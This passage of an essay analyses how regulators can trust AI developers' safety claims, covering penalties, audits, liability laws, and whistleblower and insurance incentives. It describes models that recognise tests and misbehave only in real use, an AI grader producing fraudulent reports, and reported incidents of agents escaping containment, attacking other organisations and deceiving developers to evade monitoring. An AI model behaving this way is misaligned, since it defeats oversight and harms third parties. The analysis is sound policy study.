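| Recognises every test and misbehaves only afterwards | 100% | 50% |

Standard testing relies on something like the first row. In the last row, the tests give no information about how the model will behave in use. The middle row assumes that the model gains equally little from being refused and from behaving well after release. Its best rate of misbehaviour is then about once in 1,000 tasks, because misbehaving more often would risk refusal and misbehaving less often would gain it too little.

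The regulator in the approval game, which needs a belief of 80% to approve a model, would refuse the one in the middle row despite its perfect record. Running 10,000 tests instead wouldn't help, because a misaligned model would misbehave a tenth as often and still have a 37% chance of passing. The extra tests would make a misaligned model less harmful, though, reducing its expected failures over 10,000 real tasks from about ten to about one. A regulator whose loss depended on the number of failures might therefore approve the model.

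A model that can only sometimes tell real use from a test can be nearly as bad as one that always can. If a few real tasks contain something that no test would, a model that misbehaves only when it sees that feature passes every test, and adding more tests of the same kind doesn't change this. Kovařík and colleagues stress that their theoretical models are simple illustrations and that results about them may not hold in reality. They advise making tests hard to distinguish from real use and not relying on numbers alone.

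A report that a model can do something dangerous is stronger evidence than a report that it can't. A model that demonstrates a dangerous ability must have it, but a low score may mean only that the model didn't use the ability during the test.

The expected penalty for lying, dF, has little effect here because a developer that sincerely reports a misleading result isn't lying. A penalty for careless testing could make developers look harder for such behaviour, but their tools for finding it are imperfect. One tool is reading the model's chain of thought, which is less revealing in Astra's case. The fraudulent grading reports also show that an AI model used as a grader can itself produce false evidence.

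### When a warning helps rivals

A developer with hard evidence of danger may still stay silent, because a warning can reveal to competitors that the developer is ahead. Ding models a laboratory that has found a verifiable hazard in its own system. A public warning lets defenders protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the laboratory has made progress and speed up its own research. An advanced laboratory has more to lose from this because its lead is more valuable.

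In his numerical example, laboratories find a hazard in 20% of projects, and 70% of those projects belong to advanced laboratories. The rival speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory giving the warning is at least 60% likely to be advanced. If every laboratory that found a hazard gave a warning, that likelihood would be 70%, and the rival would always speed up. But advanced laboratories would then mostly keep quiet, and warnings would no longer signal progress. In equilibrium, advanced laboratories report 18% of their hazards, the others report 28%, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

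Silence is therefore very weak evidence of safety. In this example, a reader who hears no warning should lower their estimate of the probability of a hazard only from 20% to about 16%. If no rival ever reacted, a third of laboratories with a hazard would report it, so the rival's response explains only part of the silence. The rest comes from the private cost of preparing a report, which Ding assumes is often high.

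Rewards for warnings can backfire. A larger reward prompts more warnings, but it also draws in more advanced laboratories, so the rival speeds up more often. In the example, warnings reduce the risk of an accident only if the rival responds to fewer than 75% of them. With a large enough reward, the rival responds every time, and the total risk is higher than if nobody could give warnings.

A confidential channel to defenders works better in the model, even if it reaches fewer of them. It lets an advanced laboratory warn defenders without alerting its rival. If the rival often responded to public warnings, every advanced laboratory would report privately, and the rival would gain nothing by responding to the public warnings that remained. It therefore responds to only 8% of public warnings. The share of hazards that defenders hear about rises from 21% to 32%, and the share that laboratories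 report publicly also rises slightly, to 24%.

These figures only illustrate the mechanism, which requires that the channel never leak. Ding also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lead were too large for that, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced laboratories would have more reason to disclose it. He acknowledges that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement about Mythos changed OpenAI's plans, but notes that OpenAI has reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

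## Penalties, audits and liability for false safety claims

As the production cost c falls towards zero, the forging cost k = c + dF shrinks to the expected penalty, dF. Approval is worth 1 in the running example, so unsafe developers stop forging only if dF is at least 1. If the chance of exposure d is 0.2, the penalty F must therefore be at least five times the gain from approval. If F is twice the gain, k is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and the regulator approves only 40% of honest developers.

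This calculation assumes that exposure comes after the forger has already profited from approval. If the regulator detects the forgery before it decides, the forger never gets the approval. It then gains 1 only with probability 1 − d, and the condition for deterrence becomes c + dF ≥ 1 − d. When c is zero, the two conditions require these penalties:

| Detection chance d | Penalty needed if detection comes after approval | Penalty needed if it comes before |
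|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99 |

Early detection always reduces the required penalty by 1, which helps a lot when detection is likely and hardly at all when it is rare. With d = 0.2 and F = 2, early detection raises honest developers' chance of approval from 40% to 50%. Withdrawing approval later recovers only part of the gain. If a model earns its revenue evenly over a year and the forgery is discovered after nine months, withdrawal adds 0.25 to F.

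Forgers respond to the penalty they expect, which may be very different from the one they eventually face. Volkswagen's emissions fraud has cost it more than €30 billion, but the company sold cars with defeat devices for years before it was caught.

A company also can't lose more than it owns, and limited liability protects its shareholders' other wealth. If a developer's assets are worth three times the gain from approval, F is at most 3 whatever fine the law sets, so when d = 0.2, k is at most 0.6. The cap is lowest for start-ups and companies near bankruptcy, which may also need approval most. The manager who decides to forge may have even less to lose, for example if they can collect a bonus and leave before anyone finds out.

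### Why audits need a commitment

Suppose the regulator can check a record before deciding whether to approve it. Each check costs the regulator 0.1 and always exposes a forgery. Forging is free, approval is worth 1 to the forger, and the penalty is 2. If the regulator checks a share x of records and approves the rest, a forger's expected payoff is (1 − x) − 2x, which is zero when x is one-third. Checking slightly more than a third of records would therefore stop all forgery.

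But once nobody forges, every check costs 0.1 and finds nothing. A regulator that hadn't committed to checking would stop, and developers would start forging again. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe the same problem in models of costly verification, where the checker pays to confirm a report it already expects to be true. Catching a forgery saves the regulator 4, so without a commitment it is willing to check only if at least 2.5% of records are forgeries, the rate at which the average saving per check (4 × 0.025 = 0.1) equals the cost.

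| | Records checked | Unsafe developers who forge | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = 2, no commitment | 33% | 2.6% | 0.449 |
| F = 2, commitment to check | 33% | 0% | 0.483 |
| F = 5, no commitment | 17% | 2.6% | 0.449 |
| F = 5, commitment to check | 17% | 0% | 0.492 |

Without a commitment to a set audit rate, the heavier penalty halves the number of audits but doesn't reduce forgery, because the forging rate depends only on the cost of an audit and the harm from a wrong approval. A legislature that raises fines without committing to an audit rate may get fewer audits and just as many false claims.

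The law can commit the regulator to checking records by setting a minimum share to check and funding the checks from a separate budget. An outside body could draw the sample, and the regulator could publish how many checks it made. A long run of clean results would then suggest that the policy was working, and developers would notice if anyone cut the checks to save money.

### Choosing what to check

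When checks are expensive, it makes sense to save them for claims that would change the decision. Ben-Porath and colleagues study a principal with one prize to award, such as a dean with one job slot to give to a department. Every candidate wants the prize, and the principal can learn a candidate's true value only by paying for a check. Under the best policy, the principal chooses a favoured candidate and a threshold. If no other candidate claims a value above the threshold, the favoured candidate wins without a check. Otherwise, the principal checks whoever made the highest claim and awards them the prize if the claim is true.

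Suppose a government uses this policy to choose between two AI suppliers. Each supplier's value to the government is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a check costs 0.08. The formula then gives a threshold of 0.4. The government checks a claim 60% of the time and gets an average value of 0.61 after the cost of checking, compared with 0.59 if it always checked the highest claim and 0.5 if it never checked.

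In this model, a supplier caught lying loses the contract but pays no fine. With F and c both at zero, deterrence requires 0 ≥ 1 − d, so d must be 1. The government therefore has to check every claim that would win the contract from the favoured supplier.

Tymofiy Mylovanov and Andriy Zapechelnyuk's *Optimal Allocation with Ex Post Verification and Limited Penalties* (2017) assumes that checking is free but happens after the award, and that the penalty can take away only part of the prize. With many candidates, the best policy shortlists everyone above a threshold and some of those below it, then picks a winner from the shortlist at random. With few candidates, it picks the candidate with the highest claim but limits how high or low a claim can be.

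The shortlist includes weaker candidates because they need a reason to be honest. If the penalty takes 40% of the prize, a weak candidate who lies and wins keeps 60%, so an honest weak candidate needs at least 60% of a strong one's chance of winning to have no reason to lie. A government could accept this when awarding research grants or computing time, but it could hardly approve dangerous models to reward their developers for admitting the danger.

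### When cheaper checks lead to less disclosure

Better tools for checking claims should raise d, but they can also change how much a developer publishes. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) studies a sender that pays for the information it makes public. Each audience member can pay to learn the truth before deciding whether to accept, at a cost that varies between members.

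Their formulas allow a striking example. Suppose that 30% of products are good, and customers buy if they think a product is at least 50% likely to be good. A wrong decision costs a customer 1. The firm gains 1 from a sale, and pays 2.1 times the variance that its published results create in customers' beliefs. Checking costs are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and the maximum falls by 5%:

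| | Maximum cost 0.526 | Maximum cost 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm publishes | A test that exposes 40% of products as bad and leaves the rest at even odds | Nothing |
| Customers who check | 57% | 60% |
| Wrong decisions | 1.5% | 12% |
| Customers' average loss, including checks | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Firm's average payoff | 0.189 | 0.18 |

At the higher cost, 5% of the customers facing even odds buy without checking, and these sales make the test just worth paying for. At the lower cost, all of them would check, so the firm doesn't pay for the test and lets customers find the good products themselves. But 40% of customers who have seen no test don't check, because they have less reason to than customers facing even odds.

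The numbers come from a narrow range of costs chosen to make the effect large. Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that such a range exists whenever customers would refuse without further information, but they also find cases where cheaper checking leads the sender to disclose more. The harm arises only if the sender can stop publishing, so a legal minimum level of disclosure would limit the problem.

### Fines in California, New York and the EU

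The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets such a minimum. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must describe and justify each redaction as fully as they can without revealing the protected information. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator can later check what they left out.

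SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The ban therefore doesn't cover false claims about smaller dangers, or about models trained with too little computing power to count as frontier models. It applies to all frontier developers, but only those with revenue above $500 million face the law's penalties.

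The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. Amendments cut this maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The law has no rule for counting violations, so a developer that repeated a false claim might face several penalties.

Like California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It said the penalties apply to false statements as well as missing reports.

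The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines apply to breaches of the Act's rules for such models and to incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. The Act's voluntary code of practice mainly raises d. Signatories with the most capable models agree to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, which gives officials something specific to check.

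For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion and a detection chance of 0.2, the maximum fines compare as follows:

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue | Largest gain from lying that the fine deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.002% | $200,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 0.006% | $600,000 |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | $300 million |

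If approval of a new model is worth $1 billion to this developer, the EU fine gives F = 1.5 and k = 0.3. A single SB 53 penalty gives k = 0.0002, so it alone would have almost no effect on whether an unsafe developer forges evidence. The $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company that can face it. The EU fine grows with the company, but at d = 0.2 it deters only lies worth less than 0.6% of annual turnover.

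SB 53 probably does more by making certain failures easy to detect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law. In February, Fortune (2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had not followed its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. In September, the group alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments, including for loss of control over its models (Forlini, 2026). Outsiders can check whether a document is missing from a company's website, but a false test result is much harder to detect without inside access. Because the law penalises developers for breaking their own commitments, a developer can also protect itself from such accusations by writing a vaguer framework.

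The law's reporting rules also have gaps. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, called that a mistake. Under the statute, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

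### California's suit and the Commission's inquiries

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under two much older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The office calls these statements misleading because, it alleges, OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite signs that its safeguards were too weak. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored evidence that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

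An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

California's older Unfair Competition Law may allow a larger penalty than SB 53 does. Its penalties run up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misleading message as a separate violation. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, under this law and a related one, for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. SB 53 leaves such remedies in place, so its $1 million cap doesn't limit what OpenAI could owe in this case.

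The investigation has already produced information that OpenAI had not volunteered. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Its public disclosure page had listed 19 incidents by mid-October, though the two counts may use different definitions. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. A developer that can withhold such records keeps d low even after an investigation starts.

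Florida sued OpenAI in June. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. PPC Land (2026) reports that the claims include fraudulent misrepresentation, and that the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation and is also suing the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Personal liability matters because a fine on the company may cost the people responsible very little.

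The European Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission had sent both companies requests for information about their agents' attacks on other organisations and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during testing, so lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. If it doesn't, the expected fine for poor containment during tests is zero, however high the maximum. A misleading reply to the Commission's questions might still be punishable.

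### Honest mistakes limit how heavy penalties can be

An enormous fine F can make up for a low detection chance d only if the authorities can distinguish fraud from error. Suppose an honest developer that publishes its record has a chance e of being fined by mistake. It expects to gain 1 − eF, so it will publish only if F is at most 1/e, but deterring forgers requires F to be at least 1/d.

If d is 0.2 and e is 0.02, any penalty between 5 and 50 deters forgers without discouraging honest developers from disclosing. If e is 0.1, the range narrows to between 5 and 10. If the authorities can't tell error from fraud at all, e equals d, and any penalty that deters forgers also takes away everything honest developers gain from approval.

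SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believed its model was safe but ignored obvious evidence to the contrary could therefore still be liable. The EU can fine developers for negligence as well as intent. California's Unfair Competition Law doesn't require the state to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone, so under that law intent mainly affects the size of the penalty.

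Developers can reduce e themselves by registering test plans in advance and keeping complete logs of runs. These records would help an honest developer show how it made a mistake, while a forger would have to falsify them too. They also give a careful developer a reason to welcome heavy penalties that its careless rivals would oppose.

### Securities law, bonds and insurance

Other arrangements can add to the expected penalty without a new fine. They affect different parts of it, and treat honest mistakes differently:

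| Arrangement | Part of the expected penalty it raises | How it treats an honest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Securities law | F, and d because investors' lawyers look for false statements | Most fraud claims require intent or recklessness, but a company is liable for even an innocent falsehood in the prospectus for a share offering |
| Forfeitable bond | F | As its terms provide, so someone has to judge what the developer knew |
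| Insurance | d, if the insurer inspects the developer, though it can lower F | It normally covers mistakes and excludes deliberate fraud |
| Whistleblower protection | d | An employee needs reasonable grounds, and investigators then look for proof |
| Reputation | F | Poorly, because customers rarely know what the developer knew |

Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, so its safety claims can now expose it to much larger shareholder suits. If a false claim raised the share price by $5 and investors bought 500 million shares at that price, they would lose $2.5 billion, more than the largest EU fine on a company with $50 billion in revenue. OpenAI's private investors can also sue for fraud, but without a public share price it is harder to bring a claim on behalf of thousands of them at once.

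Securities law protects investors, not the people an unsafe model might harm. Investors have no loss to recover if a false safety claim doesn't affect the share price. Courts also tend to dismiss lawsuits over vague statements, such as a promise to take safety seriously, because no reasonable investor would rely on them. The company or its insurers usually pay any damages, so the managers responsible may pay little.

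The law is also harder on partial disclosure than on silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a pure omission doesn't violate the main rule against misleading statements, but a half-truth can. A developer that published seven favourable tests and hid three bad ones might be liable, while one that published none would be safer. Lawyers may therefore advise a listed developer to publish less, and readers would have to be sceptical of silence even where the law doesn't punish it.

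A bond addresses the risk that a company cannot afford a penalty. The developer deposits a sum with a third party before approval and forfeits it if an adjudicator finds fraud. Mining companies in the United States post similar bonds to guarantee that they will restore the land. If no other penalty applied and d were 0.2, the bond would have to be five times the gain from approval. At 5% a year, tying up that money for two years would cost an honest developer half the gain. If better audits raised d to 0.5, a bond of twice the gain would be enough, and tying it up for two years would cost a fifth of the gain.

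Bonds would favour rich developers over new ones that can't raise the deposit. The money also has to stay locked up until a forgery would probably have been discovered, which may take longer than a model's commercial life. If the regulator kept forfeited bonds, it would profit by calling mistakes fraud, so the money should go elsewhere.

Insurance can weaken deterrence. If the penalty is 5 and an insurer pays 80% of it, the developer loses only 1, and at d = 0.2 k falls from 1 to 0.2. Excluding fraud from the policy prevents this only where the insurer can prove that the developer lied. But an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect a model before covering it, and can refuse to pay if the developer deceived it. This benefit is limited when the possible harm far exceeds the policy's maximum payout, because the insurer doesn't cover losses above that amount.

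### Whistleblowers and reputation

The detection chance, d, depends partly on how many people know about a forgery. If each of them has an independent 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 26% with ten people and 60% with thirty. Software that lets one person forge a record alone therefore lowers d as well as c. Going from ten people to one reduces d from 26% to 3% and raises the penalty needed for deterrence from about 4 to 33.

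SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give monthly updates on any resulting investigation.

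These protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed them and removed protection for contractors. An engineer outside the safety team can still report a violation under an older state law, but that law may not help if the danger breaks no rule. The new section doesn't protect employees who go to the press, and reports to the Attorney General are exempt from public records requests. Customers will see only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

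The law offers no reward either, although an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees. By contrast, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Similar rewards would raise the 3% chance of reporting, but they might also attract more mistaken accusations. That is a reason to pay only after investigators confirm a report.

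The risk of losing its reputation can deter a developer from making false safety claims, even without a court. Suppose that being trusted is worth an extra 0.3 on each later release, and each release has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The developer then expects nine more releases, so it would lose 2.7 if it lost its reputation. Multiplying this by d = 0.2 gives k = 0.54. If competition lowered the chance of another release to 50%, the developer would expect only one more, and k would fall to 0.06. Reputation therefore deters least when a developer thinks the current release may decide whether it survives.

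The threat of losing customers also depends on whether they care about the false claim. A business that uses a model to write code may not leave because the developer exaggerated how thoroughly it tested the model for biological weapons risks, because most of the harm would fall on others. Governments and large customers could write safety claims into their contracts, with a right to cancel if a claim proves false. The developer would then lose revenue soon after a false claim was exposed, even from customers that would otherwise have stayed.
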